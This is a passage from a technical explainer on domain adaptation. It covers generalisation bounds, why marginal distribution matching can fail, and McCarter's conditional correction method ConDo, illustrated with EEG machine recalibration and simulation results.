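This term comes from the errors of the best joint classifier, $h^*$. The target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on the target. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most $\tfrac12d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$, and the source disagreement rate is at most $R_S(h)+R_S(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities bounds the target error of $h$ by $R_S(h)+\tfrac12d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}+\lambda$, where $\lambda=R_S(h^*)+R_T(h^*)$.

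For the two-group example, let $\mathcal H$ contain every rule that flags readings above some threshold. Two such rules disagree on the readings between their thresholds. The interval from about 3 to 10 contains 29% of source readings and 75% of target readings, the largest difference for any interval. The table gives the terms of the bound for unlimited data, so the sampling term is zero.

| | source error | half the divergence | $\lambda$ | upper bound | actual target error |
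|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no correction | 0.047 | 0.455 | 0.089 | 0.591 | 0.060 |
| percentile map | 0.047 | 0 | 0.504 | 0.551 | 0.488 |

An analyst without target labels would see the source error stay the same and the divergence disappear, but could not see the increase in $\lambda$, because computing it requires the error of $h^*$ on the target. The upper bound falls slightly, while the actual error increases eightfold.

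### MMD and Wasserstein versions

The only step of the proof that uses the divergence is the comparison of disagreement rates, so another distance can take its place. By the definition of MMD, the average of a function in the kernel's space differs between source and target by at most the function's norm times the MMD. If the disagreement between $h$ and $h^*$, as a function of $x$, has norm at most $c$, then

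$$R_T(h)\le R_S(h)+c\;\mathrm{MMD}+\lambda .$$

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents a bound of this kind, with further terms for sampling error. A very wide kernel makes the MMD small but can make $c$ very large, so their product is not necessarily small. The survey also covers bounds for regression, which would apply if the hospital wanted to predict a patient's age from EEG features. One of these contains the best achievable target error and the disagreement between the best source and best target models. Like $\lambda$, these quantities cannot be estimated without target labels.

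*Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport* (2016) gave the first guarantees based on the Wasserstein distance, after transport methods had already shown good experimental results. Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, prove a version under a different assumption. They require each classifier's output to change by at most $K$ per unit of distance in the features. The disagreement $|h-h^*|$ then changes by at most $2K$ per unit, and

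$$R_T(h)\le R_S(h)+2K\,W_1+\lambda ,$$

where $W_1$ is the smallest average distance (instead of squared distance) that moves one distribution onto the other. In the uncorrected example $W_1$ is 2.5, so this bound exceeds 1 and conveys nothing if $K$ is above 0.2.

The Gaussian distance can't replace $W_1$ in this bound, because $W_1$ can still be positive after matching reduces the Gaussian distance to zero, even when the source and target have the same mix of patients.

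Rakotomamonjy, Flamary and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift*, replace $\lambda$ with terms that show the effect of composition. One term is the best achievable source error multiplied by

$$1+\sup_{k,z}\frac{p_T(y=k)}{p_S(y=k)}\cdot\frac{p_T(z\mid y=k)}{p_S(z\mid y=k)} .$$

The supremum is at least 1, and it equals 1 when both the class proportions and the distributions within each class match. In the uncorrected example, the classes look the same on both machines, but seizures are three times as common in the target, so the supremum is 3. The other new term measures how much the correct labels for the same transformed features differ between the domains. Rakotomamonjy and colleagues say training cannot directly control this term.

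### Matching can fail with equal proportions

Equal class proportions remove the lower bound, but $\lambda$ can still grow. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, source readings are spread evenly from −1 to 0 and are positive above −0.5, while target readings are spread evenly from 1 to 2 and are positive below 1.5. Half of each domain is positive, and a rule that labels everything between −0.5 and 1.5 as positive makes no errors in either domain, so $\lambda=0$.

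Gaussian transport subtracts 2 from the target readings, which matches the two distributions exactly. But a target reading of 1.2, whose label is positive, becomes −0.8, where source labels are negative. Labels are reversed in this way at every value, so any classifier's source and target error rates sum to 1, and $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1. The map $1-x$ matches the distributions equally well and keeps every label right. As with the earlier mirror-image maps, unlabelled data give no reason to prefer either map.

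Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give an example in which even the rule for the labels stays fixed. Each case has two features, and its label is positive when the second is above zero. The two features always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. A network could keep only the second feature and predict a positive label when it is above zero, or keep only the first and predict a positive label when it is below zero. Either way, the source error is zero and the kept feature has the same distribution in source and target, but the target error is 0% with the second feature and 100% with the first.

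They also prove that this risk is general. A shared representation $\phi$ restricts the classifiers to those that use $\phi(x)$. Since the divergence is a maximum over classifiers and $\lambda$ is a minimum, this restriction can only reduce the divergence and increase $\lambda$. Minimising the source error and the divergence therefore does not minimise the upper bound.

### Overlap and lost information

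Johansson and colleagues argue that requiring equal distributions is often unnecessarily strict. If the source contains enough examples of every kind of case in the target, a model can learn all of them even if their frequencies differ. In the two-group example, the source density is never less than a third of the target density, so every common type of target reading also occurs in the source. The MMD can be large despite such coverage, and Johansson and colleagues give a pair of problems in which it is smaller for the problem where the source fails to cover the target.

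Their alternative bound assumes covariate shift in the original features:

$$R_T\ \le\ \mathbb E_S[w(z)\,\ell]\;+\;M\,d_{\text{supp}}\;+\;\eta .$$

The first term is the source loss $\ell$ weighted by $w$, which is the ratio of target to source density wherever the source density is at least some threshold, and 1 elsewhere. The second is the largest possible loss, $M$, times the excess probability of the target in regions where the source density is below the threshold. The third, $\eta$, is the extra target error caused by information the representation discards. An analyst can estimate the first two terms, but not $\eta$.

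The third term is necessary because losing information can violate the covariate shift assumption, as the first section noted. If $\phi$ gives several recordings the same value of $z$, the probability of seizures at that value is an average over those recordings. The average can change if the target contains the recordings in different proportions. An invertible $\phi$ gives each recording a different value of $z$, so $\eta$ is zero.

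This protection requires the same invertible function in both domains. A target-to-source map changes only the target readings, so even an invertible map can give a target patient the same reading as a different kind of source patient. The Gaussian map in the two-group example is invertible, since it is a straight line with a positive slope, but it moves a typical seizure reading of 5 to 2.64, where most source patients are healthy. The new bound does not cover that example directly, because covariate shift does not hold when a reading of 3.5 implies a 50% chance of seizures in the source and a 90% chance in the target.

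Johansson and colleagues used handwritten digits to test the effect of composition. The source contained all ten digits, and they removed more and more digits from the target. In one version, the source and target images were otherwise of the same kind, so ordinary training on the source already worked well. The domain-adversarial network performed steadily worse as they removed more digits. In the other version, the target digits were superimposed on photographs. Matching helped when few digits were missing, but as more were removed, it eventually did no better than training on the source alone.

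They then kept the learned features and retrained only the final predictor on target labels. This restored almost all of the accuracy of full training on target labels. The features therefore still contained the information needed to recognise the digits, and most of the error came from applying the source's decision rule to them.

### When the bounds support matching

The upper bounds support matching when $\lambda$ is small, meaning that one classifier works well on both domains. Ben-David and colleagues consider this case the most relevant for domain adaptation. The source error and the divergence then account for most of the bound, so reducing the divergence without increasing $\lambda$ gives a better guarantee. Zhao and colleagues prove another upper bound, whose last term is the difference between the domains' labelling rules. This term is zero under covariate shift, so matching the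 features while keeping the source error small is then enough. Johansson and colleagues show that covariate shift must hold for the transformed features, not only for the original ones.

Matching helps in the digit experiments when the images are digits on photographs and no classes are removed. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on source data alone gave more than 55% accuracy on these images. Adding unlabelled target images raised accuracy to more than 80%, and training with target labels gave more than 95%.

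Matching can still help when the mix of cases changes slightly, if the change in measurement is large. Suppose that 30% of version 2 patients have seizures, instead of 75%, and that version 2 again reports $2L+10$. Without correction, the old model from the two-group example flags nearly everyone and is wrong for 66% of target patients. Gaussian transport misplaces the average reading by only $0.05\times5=0.25$ and reduces the error to 5.5%, compared with 4.8% for a perfect correction. If the machine has not changed, the same correction raises the error from 4.8% to 5.5%.

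When the shift is small, the analyst can also limit the possible harm without target labels. A map $g$ can change the correctness of a prediction only if it changes the prediction itself, so

$$|R_T(h\circ g)-R_T(h)|\ \le\ \Pr_T\big[h(g(x))\ne h(x)\big].$$

The hospital can compute the right-hand side by running the old model on each new recording before and after correction. When the machine has not changed, Gaussian transport changes 2.3% of predictions if 30% of the target patients have seizures, and 55% if 75% do. A large percentage doesn't show that the correction is wrong, because the right correction for a machine that doubles every amplitude also changes many predictions. When the percentage is large, the hospital needs evidence that the two groups of patients are comparable, such as referral records or diagnoses for some of the new patients. The same applies to age or any other confounder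 that affects the features. If the groups are not comparable, the hospital needs a method that accounts for the difference by reweighting patients or matching only patients of the same kind.

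## Nonlinear and heteroscedastic relationships: a controlled comparison

The confounder in the previous section had only two values, but many confounders are continuous. Suppose the hospital used version 1 of its EEG machine on patients of all ages and has so far used version 2 only on patients over 40. Some EEG features change with age, perhaps nonlinearly, and may vary more between patients at some ages than at others. The nonlinearity and the uneven variance both affect the correction, even when the machines differ only in gain and offset.

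The word "nonlinear" can describe three parts of this problem:

- The change of measurement is nonlinear in the earlier example where version 2 reports $e^x$, which no affine map can correct.
- The relation between confounder and feature is nonlinear if, for example, a feature stays level until age 50 and then rises steeply.
- The predictor is nonlinear if the diagnostic model is, for example, a neural network.

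An affine map can still be exactly right when only the predictor or the relation between confounder and feature is nonlinear. McCarter restricts the correction to affine maps partly for this reason, arguing that sensor outputs and genomic data typically shift in simple ways even where the input-output mapping is nonlinear. The form of the predictor does not affect which map is correct, although a steep predictor magnifies any error in the map. The rest of this section covers the relation between confounder and feature when the change of measurement is affine.

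### How noise affects the correction

Let $z$ be a patient's age in decades, spread evenly from 0 to 8 in the source and from 4 to 8 in the target. Let $m(z)$ be the average feature at age $z$, and $s^2(z)$ the variance among patients of that age. The law of total variance splits the overall variance into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(x)=\operatorname{Var}\big(m(z)\big)+\mathbb E\big[s^2(z)\big].$$

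The first part comes from differences between ages and the second from differences between patients of the same age. Statisticians call the second part noise, but a correct map preserves it because the differences here are real. The noise is heteroscedastic if $s^2(z)$ depends on $z$.

Suppose that the machine has not changed, so the correct map is the identity, and that the feature equals $z$ with no noise. The source then has mean 4 and variance $8^2/12=5.33$, and the target has mean 6 and variance $4^2/12=1.33$. The ratio of standard deviations is 2, and Gaussian transport from target to source is

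$$g(x)=4+2(x-6)=2x-8 .$$

An 80-year-old's reading of 8 stays at 8, but a 40-year-old's reading of 4 becomes 0, the reading of a newborn on version 1. The rMSE is 2.31. If the hospital later uses version 2 on patients of all ages and keeps the same map, the rMSE rises to 4.62, and a newborn's reading becomes −8. In the pooled datasets, the feature would rise by 1 unit per decade of age on version 1 and by 2 on version 2.

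The corrected readings are spread evenly from 0 to 8, exactly like the source, so the Gaussian distance and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) are both zero despite the error.

When the correct map is the identity, the error in each reading is the distance the fitted map moves it. For Gaussian transport, the squared rMSE is therefore the squared Gaussian distance between the two populations, $(\mu_S-\mu_T)^2+(\sigma_S-\sigma_T)^2$. Noise with mean zero changes only the second term. The table shows its effect for several kinds of noise. Rows two to four have the same average noise variance in the source, 5.33.

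| Standard deviation of noise at age $z$ | source variance | target variance | slope of map | rMSE on target | rMSE with all ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.33 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 2.31 | 4.62 |
| 2.31 at every age | 10.67 | 6.67 | 1.26 | 2.11 | 2.67 |
| $z/2$ | 10.67 | 10.67 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| $(8-z)/2$ | 10.67 | 2.67 | 2.00 | 2.58 | 5.16 |
| $2z$ | 90.67 | 150.67 | 0.78 | 3.40 | 2.64 |

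Homoscedastic noise adds the same amount to both variances. This moves the slope towards its correct value of 1 but never past it. Heteroscedastic noise can move the slope in either direction, depending on whether the noisier patients are more common in the source or the target.

With noise of $z/2$, older patients vary more, which exactly offsets their narrower range of ages. The two variances are therefore equal, so the map is $x-2$ and every reading is wrong by the same amount. An analyst who compares the variances would correctly conclude that the machine's gain has not changed, but only by coincidence, and would still attribute the difference of 2 in the means to the machine. With noise of $(8-z)/2$, the target's patients vary less than the source's, and the error is larger than with no noise. With noise of $2z$, the map compresses the readings instead of stretching them.

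A more flexible map would not help. When the machine has not changed, Gaussian transport is the least harmful way to match the means and variances, because it moves the readings the least. A map that matches the whole distribution must move them at least as much. The same lower limit applies when the machine has changed, because the measurement and the correction together act as one map from true readings to corrected ones.

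### Why a curved relation can rule out an exact match

In the noiseless example, age was uniformly distributed in both datasets and the feature was a linear function of age, so the feature was also uniformly distributed in both. The two feature distributions differed only in location and scale, so an affine map could match them exactly. A curved relationship usually gives the two feature distributions different shapes.

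One of the relations in McCarter's simulation has the average

$$m(z)=1+4\,\max(z-5,\,0)^2 ,$$

which stays at 1 until age 50 and reaches 37 at age 80. Ignore the noise for now. In the source, five eighths of patients are under 50 and have a reading of exactly 1. In the target, only a quarter do. An affine map with a non-zero slope sends different readings to different values, so at most a quarter of the corrected readings can coincide. With a slope of zero, all of them coincide. No affine map produces a share of five eighths.

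Gaussian transport still returns a map, with an rMSE of 4.9 on the target. Full optimal transport matches the two distributions exactly by giving everyone under 65 a reading of 1. This erases the differences among patients aged 50 to 65, who make up three eighths of the target. Its rMSE is 6.4.

No affine map brings the MMD to zero here, so the best map depends on the kernel. For a very narrow Gaussian kernel, only the shares of readings at exactly 1 matter. The squared MMD is $(0.625-0.25)^2=0.14$ for the identity, which is the correct map, and $(0.625-1)^2=0.14$ for a map that sends every reading to 1. With equal populations, keeping the source fixed gave such a collapse a higher MMD than the correct map, but with this curve and these ages, a narrow kernel gives both the same value.

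Heteroscedastic noise can also change the shape of the distribution when the relation is a straight line. In the example with noise of $z/2$, the source and target have the same variance, but their skewnesses are 0.92 and 0.34. An affine map with positive slope leaves skewness unchanged, so it can't map one distribution exactly onto the other. A discrepancy that remains after the best affine correction may therefore mean that the populations differ, that the change of measurement is nonlinear, or both.

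### The simulation

McCarter compared the two objectives on simulated data with one feature and one continuous confounder. The confounder is uniform on [0, 8] in the source and on [4, 8] in the target, as in the example above. (The experiment uses the words "source" and "target" the other way round.) The 2024 version gives the formulas. The feature is Gaussian at each value of $z$, with one of three relationships:

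| Relationship | average at $z$ | standard deviation at $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| linear homoscedastic | $4z+1$ | $1$ |
| linear heteroscedastic | $4z+1$ | $z+1$ |
| nonlinear heteroscedastic | $4r^2+1$, where $r=\max(z-5,0)$ | $r^2+1$ |

The target instrument reports $2x+5$ for a true value of $x$, so the correct map is $(x-5)/2$. In other runs, McCarter removed the change of measurement, the difference in the confounder, or both. None of the baseline methods uses the confounder.

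The table gives the 2022 preprint's average rMSE over five random runs for each setting without added noise. The main figures are errors on the target readings used to fit the map. The figures in parentheses are errors on held-out readings from the target instrument, with the confounder drawn from the source's distribution. In the hospital, the held-out readings would be recordings from version 2 made after it came into use for all ages.

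| What differs | Method | linear homoscedastic | linear heteroscedastic | nonlinear heteroscedastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| confounder and measurement | no correction | 30.5 (23.6) | 31.8 (24.6) | 18.1 (13.5) |
| | Gaussian transport | 9.4 (17.8) | 8.8 (10.7) | 4.6 (3.8) |
| | MMD | 8.3 (6.1) | 7.7 (5.6) | 116.8 (79.6) |
| confounder only | no correction | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| | Gaussian transport | 9.6 (17.0) | 7.5 (9.6) | 4.1 (3.5) |
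| | MMD | 8.8 (6.8) | 7.5 (5.8) | 6.0 (4.8) |
| measurement only | no correction | 24.3 (24.5) | 22.5 (24.5) | 14.0 (13.4) |
| | Gaussian transport | 1.3 (1.3) | 2.0 (2.1) | 2.0 (1.9) |
| | MMD | 3.3 (3.2) | 2.4 (2.5) | 3.7 (3.7) |

When only the measurement differs, Gaussian transport removes 86% to 95% of the error on the readings used to fit it, whatever the relationship between confounder and feature. With unlimited data it would remove all the error, because the change is affine and the populations are the same. The remaining error is about what sampling would produce. With 200 readings in each batch, the size of the training sets in a closely related experiment in the 2024 version, chance differences between the samples give an rMSE of about 1 in the linear homoscedastic case. When neither the confounder nor the measurement differs, both methods have errors between 1.0 and 1.5.

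When only the confounder differs, the readings need no correction, and both methods make them less accurate. When both differ, each method improves on the uncorrected data in the linear cases but still has most of the error it introduces when only the confounder differs. McCarter's conditional methods, explained in the next section, had errors between 0.5 and 4.6 on the same data.

The size of the improvement depends on how the experimenter chose to change the measurements. Gaussian transport cancels any positive gain and any offset, so its error in the linear homoscedastic case would stay near 9 for any such change. If the target instrument had added 5 to each reading and changed nothing else, the uncorrected error would have been 5, and Gaussian transport would have nearly doubled it. With an offset of 50, Gaussian transport would have removed more than four fifths of the error.

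### Checking the Gaussian transport results

The law of total variance predicts the results for Gaussian transport without another simulation. In the linear homoscedastic case, the variance of $4z$ is $16\times5.33=85.3$ in the source and $16\times1.33=21.3$ in the target, and the noise adds 1 to each. The source and target means are 17 and 25. The next table shows the same calculation for all three relationships, with both populations measured on the source instrument's scale.

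| | linear homoscedastic | linear heteroscedastic | nonlinear heteroscedastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean: source, target | 17, 25 | 17, 25 | 5.5, 10 |
| standard deviation: source, target | 9.3, 4.7 | 10.8, 8.5 | 9.3, 11.4 |
| slope relative to the correct map | 1.97 | 1.27 | 0.81 |
| calculated rMSE | 9.2 (18.1) | 8.3 (10.6) | 5.0 (4.0) |
| reported rMSE, both shifts | 9.4 (17.8) | 8.8 (10.7) | 4.6 (3.8) |

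The calculated errors are close to the reported ones. This agreement and the uncorrected errors, for which the formulas give 30.4, 31.2 and 18.9, suggest that the 2022 preprint used the same formulas as the 2024 version.

In the linear cases, most of the error on the fitted readings comes from the difference of 8 between the means. Noise can't reduce that part, so the errors with homoscedastic and heteroscedastic noise differ little. The effect of noise is clearer in the held-out errors, because those readings extend below the range used to fit the map. With homoscedastic noise, the slope is almost twice what it should be, so the error grows from 9.4 to 17.8. With heteroscedastic noise, the slope is nearly right and the error grows only from 8.8 to 10.7.

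The heteroscedastic case differs from the homoscedastic one in the amount of noise as well as its pattern. Constant noise with the heteroscedastic case's average source variance, 30.3, would give a slope of 1.50 and a held-out error of 13.1. The amount of noise therefore accounts for most of the improvement in the slope (1.97 to 1.50), and the growth of noise with $z$ accounts for the rest (1.50 to 1.27).

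The raw errors are hard to compare across the three cases because the features are on different scales. In the nonlinear case, the flat part of the curve reduces the difference between the means from 8 to 4.5, and the uncorrected error is also much smaller. The low errors there don't by themselves show that Gaussian transport copes better with curves than with straight lines. On the fitted readings, Gaussian transport leaves 31%, 28% and 25% of the uncorrected error, so the three cases differ less in relative error than in raw error.

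The simulation has no nonlinear case with constant noise, so its results alone can't separate the effect of the curve from that of the noise, but the formulas can. With a constant standard deviation of 1, the calculated error for the curve is 4.9 instead of 5.0, so the heteroscedastic noise makes almost no difference to this error. The curve also explains why the slope is too small instead of too large. Most source patients are on the flat part of the curve, so the feature varies less in the source than in the target, even though the source covers a wider range of $z$.

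### Reading the MMD results

The results for MMD are harder to interpret because they depend on the optimiser as well as the objective. The preprint's tables give no standard errors, but we can gauge the effect of chance from the results for Gaussian transport. Since Gaussian transport cancels the change of measurement, its error should be the same whether or not the measurement differs. The reported pairs of errors are 9.4 and 9.6, 8.8 and 7.5, and 4.6 and 4.1, so chance alone can produce a difference of more than 1 between averages of five runs. In the linear cases, MMD's error on the fitted readings is at most about 1.1 lower than Gaussian transport's, which is too small a difference to rank the methods.

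The held-out errors differ much more. In the linear homoscedastic case with both shifts, the error is 6.1 for MMD and 17.8 for Gaussian transport. The optimiser probably stopped at a map other than the one with the lowest MMD, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean that MMD is the better objective. Because both populations are close to uniform in this case, the map with the lowest MMD should be close to the Gaussian map and have a similar error.

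The gradient of the MMD with respect to the slope multiplies each reading's contribution by the reading itself. The target readings average 55, so the gradient for the slope is roughly 55 times the gradient for the offset. Gradient descent can lower the average from 55 to the source's 17 by shrinking the slope while barely changing the offset. Multiplying every reading by $17/55$ would give an rMSE of 8.2 on the fitted readings and 6.1 on the held-out ones, compared with the reported 8.3 and 6.1. The same calculation comes within about 15% of the reported MMD errors in the other noise-free linear settings where the confounder differs.

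This explanation is an inference, since the preprint tabulates errors but not slopes. If it is right, MMD's low held-out error is an accident of the starting point and the scale of the data. Relative to the correct map, MMD's slope would be 0.62, which would compress the differences between patients, whereas matching the variances requires a slope of 1.97, which would exaggerate them. Standardising the readings first, the remedy from section two, could raise the held-out error by letting the optimiser match the source more closely.

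The error of 116.8 in the nonlinear case is more than six times the uncorrected error. An error that large means the map put the readings far outside the range of the source, which no map close to the minimum of the MMD would do. Since the figure is an average of five runs, a single failed run could account for it. For example, if four runs had an error of 14, an error of about 530 in the fifth would produce this average.

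McCarter repeated every setting with independent noise of variance 1 added to the target readings after the change of measurement. Even the correct map then has an error of about 0.5, because it halves the noise along with the readings. The noise made little difference to Gaussian transport. With both shifts, Gaussian transport had errors of 9.5, 9.5 and 5.7, and held-out errors of 17.8, 11.7 and 4.2. MMD had errors of 7.5, 9.1 and 14.0, and held-out errors of 5.5, 7.0 and 9.7.

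The fall from 116.8 to 14.0 suggests unstable optimisation, since such a small amount of noise barely changes the distributions. The same noise raised MMD's error in the nonlinear case from 3.7 to 8.9 when only the measurement differed, so the fall doesn't show that noise helps. A plausible cause of the instability is the few target readings near 80 or above that the curve produces. Each contributes to the gradient for the slope in proportion to its size, so a batch that contains several of them can cause a very large step. Vanishing gradients, the other difficulty from section two, could prevent a recovery once the readings are far from the source.

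When only the confounder shifted, adding noise did not change the pattern. The error was about 1.0 for each relationship without correction, compared with 9.5, 8.3 and 4.6 with Gaussian transport and 7.3, 8.5 and 4.7 with MMD. As in the two-group example, descent moves away from the correct map even when it starts at that map.

McCarter's 2024 version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, changed the methods and averaged ten runs instead of five. For this experiment, it fits MMD with the AdamW optimiser, which adapts the step size for each parameter and so reduces the imbalance between slope and offset. The figure of 116.8 comes from an earlier implementation, so it does not measure how MMD performs on curved relationships in general. The 2024 version charts the errors for the same eight combinations of confounder shift, measurement shift and added noise. McCarter reports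 that the conditional methods strongly outperform both baselines whenever the confounder's distribution differs, and are no worse otherwise.

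## Matching conditional distributions instead

In the two-group example, the two machines' distributions agree when the analyst compares patients with seizures and healthy patients separately, so no correction is needed. If version 2 reports $2L+10$, the group averages are 20 and 10 on version 2 and 5 and 0 on version 1. The straight line that sends 20 to 5 and 10 to 0 is $(x-10)/2$, which is the correct map whatever the size of the groups. If version 2 had the opposite polarity, the same calculation would give a negative slope, so the group averages also determine the sign of the slope, which marginal matching often cannot.

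### Generalized label shift and confounded shift

Two assumptions justify this kind of matching. Tachet des Combes and colleagues introduced generalized label shift in 2020, in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*. It requires a function $g$, applied to both datasets, for which

$$p_S(g(x)\mid y)=p_T(g(x)\mid y)\quad\text{for every label } y .$$

Confounded shift, as McCarter defines it, requires a function that acts only on the target:

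$$p_S(x\mid z)=p_T(g(x)\mid z)\quad\text{for every value } z \text{ of the confounder.}$$

Both assumptions allow the groups to differ in size. They differ mainly in what $g$ may discard. A function that sends every recording to the same number satisfies the first equation, and only the need to predict $y$ rules it out. If $g$ is invertible, the first equation holds only when the machines already agree within each class, so any $g$ that removes a machine difference must lose information, at least about which machine made the recording. The second equation leaves the source unchanged, so $g$ must reproduce the full distribution of version 1 readings at each $z$.

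Confounded shift is therefore the stronger assumption. McCarter shows that the two assumptions are equivalent if the confounder is the label and $g$ takes as input which machine made each recording and leaves version 1 recordings unchanged. Under confounded shift, the confounder can also be something other than the label, such as age, or several variables at once.

### Which variable to hold fixed

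Whether to match within labels depends on the causal direction between label and recording. In this case, epilepsy causes abnormal recordings. If the two machines' patients differ only in how many have epilepsy, any difference that remains between the machines' recordings after grouping patients by epilepsy status comes from the machines, so conditional matching is correct here, not marginal matching.

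Matching conditional distributions can do worse than matching marginal ones when the recording determines the label. Suppose versions 1 and 2 of the machine record identically and see the same kinds of patients, with amplitudes that follow $N(0,1)$. One neurologist labels version 1 traces abnormal when the amplitude is above 1, and another labels version 2 traces abnormal when it is above 0. The overall distributions agree, so marginal matching correctly leaves the data unchanged. But abnormal traces average 1.53 on version 1 and 0.80 on version 2, and normal traces average −0.29 and −0.80. Matching these averages maps a version 2 amplitude $x$ to $1.14x+0.62$, with an rMSE of 0.63.

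The analyst should hold fixed a variable that explains why the two populations differ and whose relation to the underlying brain activity is the same in both. Even when the recording determines the label, the label is the right variable if the hospital used it to assign patients to machines, for example by sending patients to version 2 because a neurologist had already called their traces abnormal. If the hospital assigned patients by age, the analyst should match within ages.

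### How ConDo fits the map

McCarter's method, ConDo (short for confounded domain adaptation), minimises the average discrepancy between comparable groups:

$$\min_g\ \sum_z w(z)\; d\big(p_S(x\mid z),\ p_T(g(x)\mid z)\big).$$

The map $g(x)=Ax+b$ is affine or location-scale. The analyst chooses the weights $w(z)$, the discrepancy $d$, and how to sample recordings at each $z$.

The default weight is proportional to $p_S(z)\,p_T(z)$, so it is large only where both machines have recorded many patients. If one of two groups makes up 25% of version 1's patients and 75% of version 2's, both groups get a weight of one half. In the age example, patients under 40 get almost no weight, because version 2 recorded none. The method estimates the two densities for a continuous confounder by smoothing with a Gaussian kernel. McCarter's 2022 preprint also considers weighting by the population in which the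 hospital will use the map, or by the sum of the two densities. The sum gives weight to ages that only one machine has covered, which makes sense only if the analyst can extrapolate the other machine's readings to those ages.

**Sampling.** For a categorical confounder, the method draws recordings at random from the patients in each group. Few patients share an exact age, so a continuous confounder such as age requires a model of the features at each value. The 2024 version uses multiple imputation, a technique for filling in missing data. It adds a copy of the dataset that contains the ages but none of the features, then uses decision-tree models to fill in the features 20 times. It does this separately for each machine.

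**Discrepancy.** One option is the squared MMD between the two samples at each $z$. Each step of gradient descent draws 8 values of the confounder and 20 recordings from each machine at each value. The other option treats the features at each $z$ as Gaussian and computes a Kullback–Leibler divergence from their means and covariances. This divergence is not symmetric. The reverse form that ConDo uses averages over the corrected target readings and, apart from constants and a factor of 2, equals

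$$-2\log|\det A|+\sum_z w(z)\Big[\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_{S,z}^{-1}A\,\Sigma_{T,z}A^\top\big)+\delta_z^\top\Sigma_{S,z}^{-1}\delta_z\Big],\qquad \delta_z=A\mu_{T,z}+b-\mu_{S,z}.$$

The trace penalises corrected readings that vary too much, and the last term penalises group averages in the wrong place. The overall data need not be Gaussian, because the formula describes only the variation among patients with the same $z$.

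For a location-scale map, McCarter solves a quadratic equation for the slope $a$ of each feature. With equal weights,

$$a^2\sum_z\big[\sigma_{T,z}^2+(\mu_{T,z}-\bar\mu_T)^2\big]-a\sum_z(\mu_{S,z}-\bar\mu_S)(\mu_{T,z}-\bar\mu_T)-\sum_z\sigma_{S,z}^2=0 ,$$

where $\bar\mu_S$ and $\bar\mu_T$ are the averages of the group means. In the two-group example with a version 2 reading of $2L+10$, this becomes $70a^2-25a-5=0$. The positive solution is $a=0.5$, and $b=\bar\mu_S-a\bar\mu_T=2.5-7.5=-5$, which is the correct map.

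The published derivation multiplies each group's term by that group's source variance. This doesn't change the solution if the variance is constant or if one map fits every group exactly. Otherwise, the solution gives extra weight to the noisiest groups and doesn't minimise the stated divergence.

### Why the log-determinant prevents collapse

The determinant of $A$ is the factor by which the map multiplies volumes, with a minus sign if the map reverses orientation, as a mirror does. A map that flattens the data in any direction has a determinant of zero, so $-2\log|\det A|$ becomes infinite. For one feature that is standard normal on both machines, the objective is $a^2-2\log|a|$. It equals 1 at the correct slope of 1, rises to 4.6 at a slope of 0.1, and grows without bound as the slope approaches 0.

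The same term prevents reversal. The slope −1 also gives an objective of 1, but a continuous path from 1 to −1 passes through 0, where the objective is infinite, whereas MMD has only a finite peak there (0.163 in the earlier example). An optimiser that starts from the identity and takes small steps therefore keeps the determinant positive. This is a drawback if the new machine reverses the polarity. In the two-group example with readings of $-(2L+10)$, the positive solution of the quadratic is 0.14, but the correct slope is −0.5.

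With several features, a positive determinant does not rule out every reversal, since a half turn has a determinant of 1. McCarter prefers the reverse divergence to the forward one partly because it takes less computation. The forward version requires inverting a new matrix for every sample whenever $A$ changes. He also reports that it is liable to flip the sign of the determinant between steps.

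### Results in the simulation

The table gives average rMSEs from McCarter's 2022 preprint for the simulation in the previous section, with changes in both the confounder and the measurement but no added noise. Figures in parentheses are held-out errors. Gaussian transport had errors of 4.6 to 9.4 on the readings used to fit the map.

| Conditional method | linear homoscedastic | linear heteroscedastic | nonlinear heteroscedastic |
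|---|---|---|---|
| divergence, linear Gaussian model | 0.5 (1.1) | 1.4 (1.4) | 3.2 (2.7) |
| divergence, Gaussian process | 0.6 (1.1) | 1.4 (1.7) | 2.3 (2.2) |
| divergence, grouped confounder values | 0.9 (1.1) | 1.6 (1.5) | 2.2 (2.2) |
| MMD | 2.9 (2.1) | 4.6 (3.4) | 4.5 (3.2) |

The first three rows differ in how they estimate the features at each value of the confounder $z$. The linear model assumes a straight line and constant noise, the Gaussian process fits a smooth curve, and the third method groups the values of $z$ and computes a mean and variance in each group.

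The error of 3.2 arises because the model of the features is wrong. The best straight line through the nonlinear curve has a slope of 2.7 in the source, which includes the whole flat part, and 8.4 in the target. The method attributes the difference between these lines to the machine. With unlimited data and no change of measurement, the quadratic equation gives a slope of 0.72 instead of 1 and an rMSE of 3.3 on the target, close to the 3.4 that McCarter reports for that case. More flexible models reduced that error to about 1.

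Conditional MMD did better than either marginal method in the linear cases but worse than the divergence. In the nonlinear case, its error was close to that of Gaussian transport. When only the confounder differed, its error in the nonlinear case was 0.000, probably because the optimiser had not moved from the identity, which happened to be the right answer. This would also explain why, with added noise, its error equalled that of the uncorrected readings to three decimal places.

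### Tests on real data

McCarter tested the method against a known answer using body measurements of US military personnel. The dataset has 93 measurements of 6,068 people. Each run drew a source sample of 500 people, 75% of them men, and a target sample of 500, 25% of them men. He distorted the target measurements with a random affine or location-scale map and used sex as the confounder. Classifiers trained on the source predicted sex and whether a person was taller than 5 feet 6 inches. Over ten runs, the conditional methods gave more accurate predictions than the marginal ones and were less likely to make the measurements worse, and the Gaussian divergence did best on every metric. But the conditional methods did not consistently recover the distortion's parameters more accurately, and Gaussian transport estimated them best for location-scale distortions.

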